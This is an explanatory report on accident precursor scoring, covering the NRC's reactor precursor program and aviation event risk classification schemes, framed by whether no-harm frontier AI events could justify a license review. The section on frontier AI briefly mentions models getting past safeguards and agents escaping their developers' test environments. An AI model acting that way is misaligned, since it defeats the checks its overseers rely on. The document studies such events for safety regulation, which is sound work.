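# Accident precursor analysis and the scoring of frontier AI near misses

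## What a precursor is and why regulators score events that hurt no one

Accident precursor analysis is the study of events that did little or no harm but could have ended in disaster if a few more things had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's commercial reactors, has run a program of this kind since 1979. Its analysts estimate how likely each event was to lead to reactor core damage, given what had already failed. Aviation safety staff also rate events, by judging which protections remained between the aircraft and a crash. Both methods were developed for machines whose accidents are rare but severe. AI developers now face events that look similar, in which a model or its user gets past a safeguard and nobody is harmed, but it is an open question whether these can be scored in the same way.

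### Why accidents teach too little

In September 1978, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues gave the NRC an outside review of its methods for estimating reactor risk, the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). They noted that commercial reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a core melt, and that this put at best an upper bound on the chance of one. This bound is weak. After 400 reactor-years without an accident, the usual statistical rule of thumb, three divided by the length of the record, shows only that the accident rate is probably below about one in 130 per reactor-year. True rates of one in 200 and one in a million would both fit that record. Six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered severe core damage.

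Tamuz (2004) observes in *Understanding Accident Precursors* that organizations in nuclear power and aviation investigate each accident in great detail but have few to learn from, and that the consequences of an accident rule out learning by trial and error. Precursors, events that fall short of an accident, are far more common and in some ways easier to study. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) points out that an accident can destroy the evidence of its own causes and make people wary of talking, whereas after a precursor the system is usually intact and witnesses are more forthcoming.

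One of the committee's cases is the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. The crew, inbound to Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood their approach instructions, descended too early and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it and United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

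Such an escape can be interpreted in two ways, though. The United crew's report could be evidence that the approach was dangerous, or that crews notice in time. The National Academy of Engineering committee called these events inherently ambiguous for that reason, and it used the space shuttle *Columbia* as an example of people resolving the ambiguity wrongly. Insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the shuttle in 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs existed. NASA staff at first treated these strikes as warnings, but began to see them as normal as flight after flight returned safely. In 2003 a piece of foam pierced *Columbia*'s heat protection, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry. Scoring each event when it happens is partly a defense against this drift, because the analyst has to write down how much protection was left.

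### The vocabulary, in one kitchen

Suppose someone leaves a pan of oil on a hot stove and goes to bed, and the oil catches fire. The *end state* is the accident to which an analyst measures closeness. Here it is a death in the house, and for a reactor it is usually core damage. The burning pan is the *initiating event*, an occurrence that starts a possible accident sequence. At a power plant, a typical initiating event is a loss of outside electricity.

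Several *barriers* stand between the pan and a death, meaning any equipment, procedure or person that can stop an event from becoming an accident. They include the smoke alarm, a sleeper who wakes and puts a lid on the pan, and a clear way out of the house.

Now suppose the alarm's battery died in March, nobody noticed until June, and no fire broke out in those months. The household spent three months in a *degraded condition*, a period when a protection was weak or missing but not yet needed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the agency's public account of its scheme, sorts all operational events into those where an initiating event occurred, with or without further equipment failures, and those where equipment was degraded but no initiating event occurred.

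An *event tree* is a diagram of the ways the fire could unfold. It starts at the burning pan and forks at each barrier: the alarm sounds or stays silent, the sleeper smothers the fire or fails to, and the way out is clear or blocked. Each path leads to either the end state or a better outcome. A *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) is a model that applies the same idea to a whole plant and gives the probability of each accident sequence.

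This example uses invented numbers for the tree. The alarm fails one time in 20. A sleeper whom the alarm wakes fails to put the fire out one time in ten, and in one of every 50 such failures the way out is blocked and the sleeper dies. A sleeper whom no alarm wakes dies half the time. Given the fire, the chance of a death is about 2.7 percent, nearly all of it from cases where the alarm fails. If the battery was already dead that night, the chance is 50 percent, nearly 20 times as high. If the sleeper happened to wake up thirsty, smelled smoke and covered the pan with a lid, the damage would be one ruined pan whether or not the battery was dead, despite the difference in risk.

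Such a fire is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A *precursor* is an event or condition that would have led to a defined accident if certain further failures had occurred. A near miss becomes a precursor when someone places it on a specific path to an accident, which requires at least a rough model of that path. The months with the dead battery can also be a precursor, even though nothing caught fire.

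The National Academy of Engineering committee deliberately chose a broad definition of "precursor", covering all the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents, so as not to close off discussion. The NRC uses the word more narrowly. In *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, Reyes (2004) told the agency's commissioners that precursors were the operating events most likely to have led to severe core damage "if additional failures had occurred". Scoring needs the narrow sense because how close an event came can only be measured against a named end state.

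### Harm, potential and closeness

There are three ways to measure how serious an event was. *Harm done* is the actual damage, which for the midnight fire is the price of a pan. *Potential harm* is how bad the end state would have been. It is greater for a fire in a house where five people sleep than for the same fire where one person sleeps, however good the alarms are. *Closeness* is how likely the end state was, given what had already happened. A *closeness score* is any rating of closeness, whether a probability or a judgment about the remaining barriers.

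Scoring events by the harm they could have caused, rather than the harm they did cause, is a real advance. Tamuz describes hospitals making this change when they adopted the language of "close calls" from other industries. But a score for potential harm doesn't measure how close the event came to causing that harm. Almost any kitchen fire could kill somebody, so a scale based only on potential would give the same score to a midnight fire in a house with a dead smoke alarm battery and a noon fire in the same house with everyone awake and standing around the stove.

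*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes two recent reactor events, and the one that did more harm came less close to an accident. On March 21, 2024, a main transformer at the Waterford plant failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire extensively damaged a second transformer, which cut off outside power to half of the plant's safety equipment, and a diesel generator took over. The plant's fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. In the other event, in 2023, an emergency diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant. The NRC classed this as a degraded condition because a backup was unavailable but no initiating event occurred that required it.

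The Waterford event did more damage than the one at Sequoyah Unit 1, but only Sequoyah was classified as a precursor. The NRC's analysts estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in a million for Waterford and about 10 in a million for Sequoyah. The potential harm was roughly the same, because the end state in both cases is core damage.

The scores differ by less than a factor of two, which is a small gap for probabilities this low, and they measure slightly different quantities. Waterford's is a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance of core damage given the initiating event and failures that occurred. Sequoyah's is the increase in core damage probability over the time the degraded condition lasted (ΔCDP). The thresholds differ as well. Sequoyah's Unit 2 scored 5 in a million, slightly lower than Waterford, but still counted as a precursor because the NRC's threshold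 is 1 in a million for a degraded condition and was 18 in a million for an initiating event at Waterford. The comparison shows that the event with flames was not necessarily the nearer to disaster, but it doesn't prove that Sequoyah was much nearer.

### How the nuclear program began

The 1978 review group's task was to judge the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400), the first PRA of commercial nuclear power. Lewis and colleagues found the method sound but the stated error bands too narrow. They also worried that the study might have missed some types of accident altogether, and some admitted to a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. They reasoned that after several hundred reactor-years, precursors of any missing type of accident might be expected to start appearing. Any that had appeared had "so far escaped recognition", with the possible exception of a fire at the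 Browns Ferry plant. The group thought it important that analysts put precursors, as they appeared, through the same kind of analysis as the 1975 study and open the results to peer review.

By then a telling precursor was already a year old, and the *Reactor Safety Study* had covered small leaks of the kind involved. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in October 1979 that a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, letting pressure fall. The operators, apparently misled by a rising water level, wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9 percent power, closing a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open again. The leak lasted more than two hours, and the operators,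 again going by the water level, cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was out of the water for long periods.

More than a year before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the maker of both reactors, wrote in an internal memorandum that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the Davis-Besse event would have uncovered the core at full power, in effect scoring how close the event had come to an accident. The National Academy of Engineering committee blamed the plant's management for not sharing the lesson with anyone outside. But the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had investigated the event, and still no guidance on what operators should do reached other plants. The Commission added that, on the *Reactor Safety Study*'s own figures, an accident like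 this was to be expected within the 400-odd reactor-years that American plants had run.

The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program that summer. According to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), the program was a response to the 1978 recommendation, but the accident at Three Mile Island shaped what it looked for. People wanted to know how likely a similar accident was, whether existing risk assessments could have predicted this one, and how close other events had come to core damage. Sattison thought the timing unfortunate because the urgency pushed the program toward assessing single events after the fact and away from broader work, such as ranking types of precursor by how often they recur.

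For the first ASP report, published in 1982, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports filed by plants and identified 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979. The program is still running, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June 2026. Hunter counted 74 precursors for the decade from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began.

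### Frontier AI and the license question

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and many now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision. These models are also involved in events that hurt no one. In a *safeguard bypass*, a user or a model gets past a protection meant to block dangerous output or actions. An agent may also escape the closed environment in which its developer was testing it. These events often cause little visible damage.

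A *license review* is a regulator's formal re-examination of whether a developer may keep its permission to train or deploy a model. Because a review is a serious step, an event that injured nobody seems a poor reason for one unless someone can show how close it came to catastrophe. Could anyone score a no-harm AI event well enough to justify a license review?

The nuclear precedent may be hard to follow for frontier AI. Sattison notes that when the ASP program started, the law already required plants to report their failures, and analysts had a published risk model to map them onto. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that it may be impossible to define a reportable precursor precisely for relatively new or immature technologies, or for systems without a quantitative risk analysis. Frontier AI is a young technology and has no end state as settled as core damage. Tamuz observes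 that people disclose less when reports are used for discipline as well as learning, and losing a license is severe discipline.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless thought the method worth using even where data were thin, because analysts could still map how an accident might develop, state the limits of their knowledge, and give bounds without being pressed for a single figure. An AI score would have to start from roughly that position. Adapting the reactor calculation to AI largely means assembling published parts, and many of the probabilities can only be assumed, so a regulator relying on the result would need to know how much it changes when the assumptions change.

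## How the NRC calculates how close an event came to core damage

On July 24, 2024, Unit 1 of the South Texas Project nuclear plant lost outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, the emergency diesel generators and backup cooling pumps started, and the core was not damaged. Hunter gives the event a score of 4×10⁻⁶, meaning a four-in-a-million chance of core damage. NRC staff start with the plant's own account of an event and check whether it is worth analyzing. Most reported events are dropped before any calculation. For the rest, staff fit the event to a mathematical model of that plant and recalculate the risk.

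### From the plant's report to an analyst's desk

Federal rules require a plant's owner to file a *licensee event report* after an event like this one, describing the equipment failures, human errors and plant response. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, compares these reports with a list of qualitative criteria and keeps any event that meets at least one. The list includes shutdowns with complications, the failure of a safety system, and events that can start a core damage accident, such as a coolant leak or a loss of outside power. Reviewers can also keep an event that doesn't meet any of the other criteria if they judge from experience that it could have led to core damage.

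Some filter of this kind is necessary. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Lochbaum, 2015), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out that any event becomes a precursor if analysts may add whatever further failures they like. A burned-out light bulb in the plant's office building would count if someone paired it with a reactor vessel rupture that made the core impossible to cool.

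For reports that pass, an NRC analyst can often avoid a full analysis. The analyst can assume the worst, for instance that a damaged pump would not have worked at all, and stop if the score is still below the threshold. They can also rule out an event if the equipment would still have worked. In November 2023, a monthly test at Dresden Unit 2 found air in the piping of an emergency cooling system, and the plant declared the system inoperable. A later evaluation concluded that there was too little air to stop the system from doing its job.

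The analyst also looks for problems that overlapped in time. Suppose a diesel generator fails its monthly test because of a fault that had been present since the last test it passed. If the plant's only other emergency generator was out for maintenance for five days that month, the plant had no working emergency generator on those days, though neither problem looks serious alone. The NRC calls these combinations *windowed events*, and analysts search up to a year of the plant's other reports for them. They can miss some because plants don't usually have to report the failure of a single *train* (one of several parallel sets of equipment) while another still works.

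An initiating event like the one at South Texas normally needs its own precursor analysis. For a degraded condition, the staff can often reuse a rating from the NRC inspection program's *Significance Determination Process*, which rates each of the plant owner's failings separately. They can't do this if the inspectors found no failing to rate, or if the rating left out another problem that existed at the same time.

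### Why a success does not count as certain

The NRC does the calculation with its own probabilistic risk assessments of individual plants, called *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk* (SPAR) models. A SPAR model contains event trees like the one for the kitchen fire, linked to *fault trees*. A fault tree breaks a system's failure down into the failures of its parts, such as a pump not starting or an operator missing a step. Each of these failures has an ordinary probability, which analysts estimate largely from the industry's operating record. Software called SAPHIRE (Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations) combines these probabilities into a probability of core damage.

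The models used to be much cruder. According to Sattison, the first precursor report, in 1982, used two sets of generic event trees, one for each of the two American reactor designs, covering four initiating events. Later analysts sorted plants into classes, and they first used models with details of individual plants to analyze the 1994 events. But the more closely a model fits one plant, the less operating data there is to support its numbers.

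To score an event, the analyst changes the model to match what went wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008) calls this a "failure memory" approach. If the plant lost outside power, the analyst sets the probability of that loss to 1, and does the same for any equipment that failed. Equipment that worked or was not called on keeps its normal probability of failure. The analyst raises that probability for equipment that was damaged but might still have worked, and choosing the figure sometimes takes extensive engineering analysis or expert judgment.

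Analysts assign a generator a chance of failing even if it ran during the event, because the score is supposed to measure how much protection remained, given what had already gone wrong. A generator that fails to start one time in 20 offers the same protection whether or not it started that day. If analysts treated observed successes as certain, every event that ended safely would score zero.

The method also limits how pessimistic an analyst can be. If pump A failed, the analyst has to score that failure, even if losing pump B would have been worse.

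For an initiating event, the score is the conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = P(core damage | the initiating event and the failures that occurred)

The probability of core damage along a single path through the event tree is the product of the probabilities that each remaining barrier fails. The NRC's software then combines the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage.

Take an invented plant with two diesel generators. It loses outside power, and generator A fails to start. Suppose that core damage now requires generator B to fail (a chance of 0.05), a steam-driven cooling pump to fail (0.04), and the crew to fail to restore power in time (0.1). If this is the only path that matters, then:

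CCDP = 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 2×10⁻⁴

This is one chance in 5,000. If generator A had started, the analyst would have left its failure probability at the ordinary 0.05, and the score would have been 1×10⁻⁵, or 20 times lower.

Real scores show the same pattern. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, which covers fiscal years 2012 and 2013, notes that a loss of outside power without complications doesn't usually reach 10⁻⁴. Three recent losses of outside power had reached it, at the North Anna, Byron and Wolf Creek plants, but in each case other safety equipment had also failed or was out of service.

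Multiplying the chances gives the right answer only if each figure takes the earlier failures into account. If generator A failed because of contaminated fuel and generator B uses the same fuel, B's chance of failing is higher than 0.05. If it rose to 0.15, the score would triple to 6×10⁻⁴. The NRC keeps industry data on these *common-cause failures* so that analysts can include them in the calculation. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, used a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant to show that a single cause can defeat several barriers.

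### Scoring a weakness that nothing called on

For a degraded condition, the analyst works out how much likelier core damage became during the *exposure time*, the period when the equipment could not have done its job:

ΔCDP = CCDP − CDP

Here CCDP is the chance of core damage over that period with the equipment failed, and CDP is the chance over the same period with the plant in its ordinary state. Both calculations use the usual frequencies for initiating events, since one could have happened at any point in the period.

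In October 2024, a diesel generator at the Waterford plant failed during a 24-hour test, and Hunter lists an exposure time of 94 days. The rates in this example are invented. Suppose the plant's core damage rate is ordinarily 5×10⁻⁶ per year and rises to 2×10⁻⁵ per year without the generator. Then:

ΔCDP = (2×10⁻⁵ − 5×10⁻⁶) × 94/365 ≈ 3.9×10⁻⁶

The subtraction removes the risk the plant would have faced anyway. Analysts subtract nothing from an initiating event's score, which is one reason the two kinds of score are not strictly comparable. If a reactor shut down while equipment was degraded, analysts calculate both scores and report the higher one.

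The score depends heavily on how long the condition lasts. In May 2024, an operator at Watts Bar Unit 2 mistakenly closed a valve in one train of a cooling system while the other train was out for maintenance, leaving the plant with neither train for four minutes. Inspectors used a set of screening questions to place the event in their lowest category. The short duration may explain that result. Four minutes is such a small part of a year that the core damage rate would have had to reach about 0.13 per year, or one damaged core every seven or eight years, for the formula to give a score of 10⁻⁶.

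Long exposures have the opposite problem, because analysts count at most one year. In fiscal years 2003 to 2012, according to the NRC, 27 percent of precursors involved conditions that had lasted a decade or longer, and 42 percent of those dated back to the plant's construction. With the invented rates above, ten years without the generator would add 1.5×10⁻⁴ to the chance of core damage, but the score would stop at 1.5×10⁻⁵. (A separate yearly index does count the full duration.)

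### Thresholds, colors and recent results

The precursor program's categories are separated by the same powers of ten as the colors inspectors use for their findings, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public account of the program.

| Score (CCDP or ΔCDP) | Category in the precursor program | Inspection color |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White |
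| 10⁻⁵ up to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow |
| 10⁻⁴ up to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻³ or above | Significant precursor | Red |

The 10⁻⁴ threshold has the clearest rationale. The estimated annual chance of core damage in most plants' risk assessments is below it, so an important precursor generally carried more risk than a year of the plant's ordinary operation. The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

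Initiating events must also meet a threshold specific to each plant. Analysts calculate what the plant's score would be if it lost its feedwater (the water that carries heat away from the reactor in normal operation) and could not restore it. They do the same for loss of the condenser, which removes heat from the plant's steam. If the larger score is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes the plant's threshold. The threshold excludes routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment was available.

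The 2024 transformer fire at Waterford scored higher than the loss of power at South Texas, but only the South Texas event was a precursor, because Waterford has a higher floor. A count of precursors therefore depends partly on where the events happened, so the scores are a better basis for comparing events.

Plants issued 165 licensee event reports in 2024. By Hunter's count, the initial screening removed 141 of them, and analysis of the other 24 identified nine precursors. The NRC doesn't rely on these reports alone because they can miss precursors. A tenth, the generator failure at Waterford, came from an inspection finding, and the plant had issued no event report for it.

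The results for eight of the ten precursors came from the inspection program. Hunter lists seven of them only as "White" and the Waterford failure only as provisionally worse than Green. Since White covers a tenfold range, a reader can't tell which of those seven came closest to core damage. The other two precursors, both at South Texas Unit 1, have numerical scores of 4×10⁻⁶ and 3×10⁻⁶, the second of which is preliminary.

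For fiscal year 2025, the NRC found no event at a commercial nuclear plant that met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence". Those criteria include significant precursors, so no event that year had a known score of 10⁻³ or more.

### Review and publication

A second analyst and the branch chief check every evaluation of a potential precursor, and more senior managers review those above the threshold. The NRC then sends each precursor analysis to the plant's owner, who has 30 days to comment on the assumptions and the result. The owner knows the equipment well but has an interest in a low score. An owner can argue for a lower score by pointing to other equipment or repairs that could have saved the core. In 2008 the NRC's review guidance specified what information an owner had to supply to support such a claim. After the review, analysts make any changes and the NRC publishes the final analysis.

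The program has often been slow. Sattison reports that it skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up, and did not finish analyzing them until 1997. It is faster now. Hunter's report of April 2025 came about nine months after the South Texas event and lists the event's score without marking it as preliminary.

Lochbaum complained in 2015 that by the time a precursor analysis is finished, the plant and the rest of the industry have already identified the necessary fixes. He knew of no analysis that had revealed a problem nobody had found months or years earlier. The NRC also makes a separate risk estimate within several days of an event to help decide how large an inspection to conduct. This estimate uses the same SPAR models with less information. The delay in precursor analysis is a serious objection to using the scores as an alarm, but it matters less when they are used as a careful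 record of how much protection was left.

### Browns Ferry, Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

The Browns Ferry fire has one of the highest scores in the program's history. On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Alabama plant started a fire while using a candle to check for air leaks in a room below the control room. The fire burned for more than six hours and damaged the cables for all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling equipment and much of Unit 2's. Workers kept both cores cool with non-emergency pumps and rigged temporary power connections with cable from a warehouse.

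According to Lochbaum, the 1982 analysis put the chance of core damage at 39 percent, and the NRC's current list rounds this to 4×10⁻¹. The figure is high because the barriers that worked were unreliable. No rule required the warehouse to stock the cable, nobody had tested the pumps as thoroughly as safety equipment, and a single mistake could have used up the little time available.

The 1979 Three Mile Island accident does not appear on the list because it damaged the core, but an event at the same reactor eleven months earlier does. On April 23, 1978, the reactor shut down from 30 percent power, and steam relief valves failed to close at the correct pressure. The reactor cooled and lost pressure rapidly, and for about a minute the operators lost the water level reading in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates coolant pressure. The event scored 6×10⁻³.

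The stuck relief valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977 resembled the Three Mile Island accident much more closely, but it scored only 10⁻³. That is just enough to count as a significant precursor, and much lower than the Babcock & Wilcox engineer's warning might suggest. The power level may partly explain the difference, since the warning concerned a reactor at full power. But analysts also calculated the score with the 1982 report's generic models, and the danger lay largely in the operators' mistake. The probability of such a misunderstanding is harder to estimate than that of a pump failure.

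Davis-Besse also had the most recent significant precursor on the list, dated February 2002, with a score of 6×10⁻³. It combined several degraded conditions discovered on different dates. Nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked, and the lid itself had deteriorated. Debris could also have clogged the sump that collects leaked coolant for reuse, and the high-pressure injection pumps might not have worked properly while recirculating that water.

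If the lid had failed and coolant had escaped, the plant might have needed both the sump and the pumps to keep the core covered. Rating each problem separately could therefore have understated the danger.

### What the plant models leave out

All these scores depend on the model of the plant, so they leave out any path to core damage that the model doesn't contain. As of July 2024, most SPAR models did not cover fires or floods that start inside the plant. Analysts did not include earthquakes in the scores of all degraded conditions until 2018, or high winds until 2020.

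When a fire causes an event, analysts adapt the model to include it. But the model can leave out fires that could have broken out while equipment was degraded. For those, analysts consult the plant's own risk studies, some from the 1990s, and judge whether fires would likely raise the risk from the degraded equipment above the threshold.

A second case at Browns Ferry shows how much of the risk a model can miss if it leaves out fires. In October 2010, a valve failure made part of a cooling system at Unit 1 unavailable. The inspection program rated the finding Red, with a risk of 7×10⁻⁴, most of it from hypothetical fires. Under the plant's procedures for such fires, operators would deliberately cut off most of its electrical power, and the NRC estimated that these procedures raised the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred.

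Early precursor reports had larger gaps. Sattison notes that for the 1990 report, analysts identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyze or there was too little information about them. By the 1997 report, analysts set aside no events for these reasons. Rankings from the earlier years therefore cover only events that analysts could model.

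Assumptions about what people would do can also change a score considerably. In the 1982 analysis, if testing had found a system in a failed state, analysts subjectively estimated that the crew had a 90 percent chance of restoring it when the repair was easy to make from the control room, and a 50 percent chance when someone had to go to the equipment. Analysts later adopted a standard worksheet to make such estimates more consistent, but the NRC acknowledged in 2008 that analysts and plant staff still disagreed about how likely a crew was to recover from particular failures in time.

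A fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in March 2010 shows how much can depend on one such estimate. The fire led to a loss of cooling for the seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's coolant. In the risk models, a serious leak through these seals becomes much more likely within 13 minutes. The operators restored cooling at 13 minutes, but the analysts still assigned an 80 percent chance that operators would fail to restore it in time. The event scored 4×10⁻⁴. If the whole score had depended on this step, an estimate of 20 percent would have reduced it to 1×10⁻⁴.

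The NRC's programs have also rated the same event very differently. Inspectors issued two White findings for Robinson, each for a risk at least 40 times lower than the precursor score. At North Anna in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power while a backup pump was out for testing, and a diesel generator then failed. The precursor analysts scored the event at 3×10⁻⁴, while the inspection program again issued a White finding.

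The loss of outside power at Wolf Creek in January 2012 scored 5×10⁻⁴ but received only a Yellow finding. The precursor analysts took the loss of power as given, because it had happened. The inspection analysts treated the loss of a transformer as a degraded condition and calculated how much risk it had added. Both approaches are legitimate, but they measure different things, and a regulator who attaches consequences to a score would have to decide beforehand which of them the score should measure.

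Analysts estimate some of the uncertainty. The published score is a mean, and the software calculates a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, based on how well the failure rates of the individual parts are known. Analysts test other assumptions, such as the chance of a successful repair, by changing them and running the model again. Neither method accounts for an accident path that nobody has thought of.

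There was already a dispute after the 1982 report about whether the scores should be read as probabilities. Science Applications, the company whose staff had written the report, asked a separate team of its own risk specialists to review it. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, concluded that the scores were "indicators" and not necessarily accurate estimates of the probability of core damage. They thought the method was reasonable for ranking events, partly because it ranked Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and other events near the top, as experts expected. This is modest evidence, since the reviewers were judging their own company's work and the expected result was obvious.

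Plant models are much better now, but a ranking of events is still easier to defend than an exact probability. If a model doubles the estimated probability of core damage for every event at a plant, the ranking stays the same, but some events will wrongly cross a fixed threshold such as 10⁻⁴.

The events provide some check on the models. Sattison argues that if analysts can't map a noteworthy event onto a risk model, the model may be inadequate. The NRC lists feedback to the SPAR models among the program's objectives. Its staff compared the precursors of fiscal year 2012 with the professional standard for probabilistic risk assessment and found that none revealed an inadequacy in current practice. But there were only eight precursors that year, so the comparison could easily have missed a rare kind of accident.

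## How aviation scores an event by the barriers that remained

The NRC can recalculate a reactor's risk after an event because it has a model of each plant. Airlines have no comparable model of a flight, because the aircraft, crew, weather, airport and surrounding traffic change from one departure to the next, and a flight can end in many different kinds of accident. A large airline's safety office can also receive as many reports in a week or two as all American reactors produce in a year, so its staff need a quick rating, mainly to decide which events to investigate.

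The usual tool is a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, describes these grids as simple and practical but notes that different people often rate the same risk differently. Likelihood is especially ambiguous for an event that has already happened, because one analyst might rate how likely the event is to recur and another how likely a recurrence is to kill someone.

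Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS), an industry working group active from 2007 to 2010, developed a method called *Event Risk Classification* (ERC). An ERC analyst takes the event as given and judges how much protection was left. Analysts computing the NRC's CCDP also take the event as given, but they calculate the probability that the remaining protection would fail.

### Two questions and a grid

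The analyst asks how severe the most credible accident would have been if the event had turned into one. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) distinguishes this from the worst outcome, which analysts typically use in an ordinary risk matrix. Considering only credible accidents keeps analysts from adding failures until any event becomes a crash, the problem Lochbaum raised about reactors.

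The analyst then asks how effective the remaining barriers were between the event and that accident. Both their number and their strength count, but barriers that had already failed do not. Chakib (2021), in *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a training presentation from an ICAO regional office, defines the four possible answers:

- *Effective*: there was a good safety margin, typically from several sound barriers.
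- *Limited*: the situation was abnormal and harder to manage, but a considerable margin remained.
- *Minimal*: some barriers were still in place, but together they offered very little protection.
- *Not effective*: the accident happened, or only luck or exceptional skill prevented it.

The two answers lead to a number in the working group's matrix.

| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
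|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries, or major damage | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An event that could not have become an accident goes in the bottom row and scores 1, whatever the state of the barriers. A diversion because a passenger fell ill would usually belong there. Each of the other 12 cells has a different number, so anyone who sees a score of 101 can tell which two answers produced it.

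The matrix also has three colors. According to Chakib, a red event needs an immediate in-depth investigation, a yellow one needs further investigation or risk assessment, and a green one goes into the safety database. ICAO allows users to change the numbers and the boundaries between colors, so comparing scores between airlines is risky.

ERC rates a single event, not the risk from all events like it. If an airline's pilots misread the same taxiway sign every week and controllers always catch the mistake early, each event can get a low score even though the sign is a serious problem.

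### The European scheme, step by step

An ERC analyst has to weigh all the remaining barriers together and describe them in one word. The European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS) keeps the same two questions but splits them into smaller ones. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires the score to reflect the safety risk of an event and "not its actual outcome".

The analyst scores severity first, starting by choosing a *key risk area*, which is the type of accident the event would most likely have become. The ten areas include airborne collision, collision on a runway, terrain collision, fire and security. The analyst then estimates how many people could have died, based mainly on the size of the aircraft. However, even a small aircraft goes in the category for more than 100 possible deaths if it was in a heavily populated area or near something like a chemical plant.

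A table assigns a letter to each combination of these two choices. A possible midair collision involving an airliner with 150 passengers gets an X, the highest severity. An aircraft that slides off a runway can get an S at most.

The analyst then works out how close the event came to being an accident. *The common European risk classification scheme*, in the version published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists eight barriers in a fixed order. The analyst finds the barrier that prevented the accident and marks it "stopped". Earlier barriers get no credit, since they did not prevent the accident. The analyst marks each later barrier "remaining", "failed" or "not applicable", and records whether each barrier marked "remaining" or "failed" is known or only assumed to be so.

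Each barrier has a weight from 1 to 5. The analyst adds the weights of the barrier that stopped the event from becoming an accident and the barriers that remained, which gives a sum from 0 to 18. Halving the sum and rounding up gives a score from 0 to 9. A low score means the event came close to an accident, and 0 means the accident happened.

| Barrier, in order | Weight | Score if it stopped the accident and all later barriers remained |
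|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 | 9 |
| 2. Planning before the flight or other activity | 2 | 6 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | 5 |
| 4. Situational awareness: people notice the danger and act | 2 | 4 |
| 5. Warning systems, and the response to them | 3 | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including "providence" | 1 | 1 |
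| 8. Low energy (only for ground damage, excursions and other injuries) | 1 | – |

The right-hand column is derived from the regulation's weights, excluding the low-energy barrier, and does not appear in the regulation itself. The score depends heavily on how late in the sequence of barriers the accident was stopped. An event gets a 1 if a pilot's last-second swerve prevented the accident, or if only luck was left to prevent it.

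The letter and the digit together make the final score, such as X3. Each score also has a numerical value, which falls by a factor of ten with every step away from the accident.

| Severity | Possible accident | Value at 0 | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 deaths | 1,000,000 | X0–X2 | X3–X4 | X5–X9 |
| S | 20 to 100 deaths | 500,000 | S0–S2 | S3–S4 | S5–S9 |
| M | 2 to 19 deaths | 100,000 | M0–M1 | M2–M3 | M4–M9 |
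| I | One death | 10,000 | I0 | I1–I2 | I3–I9 |
| E | Injuries that are not life-changing, or minor damage | 1,000 | – | E0–E1 | E2–E9 |

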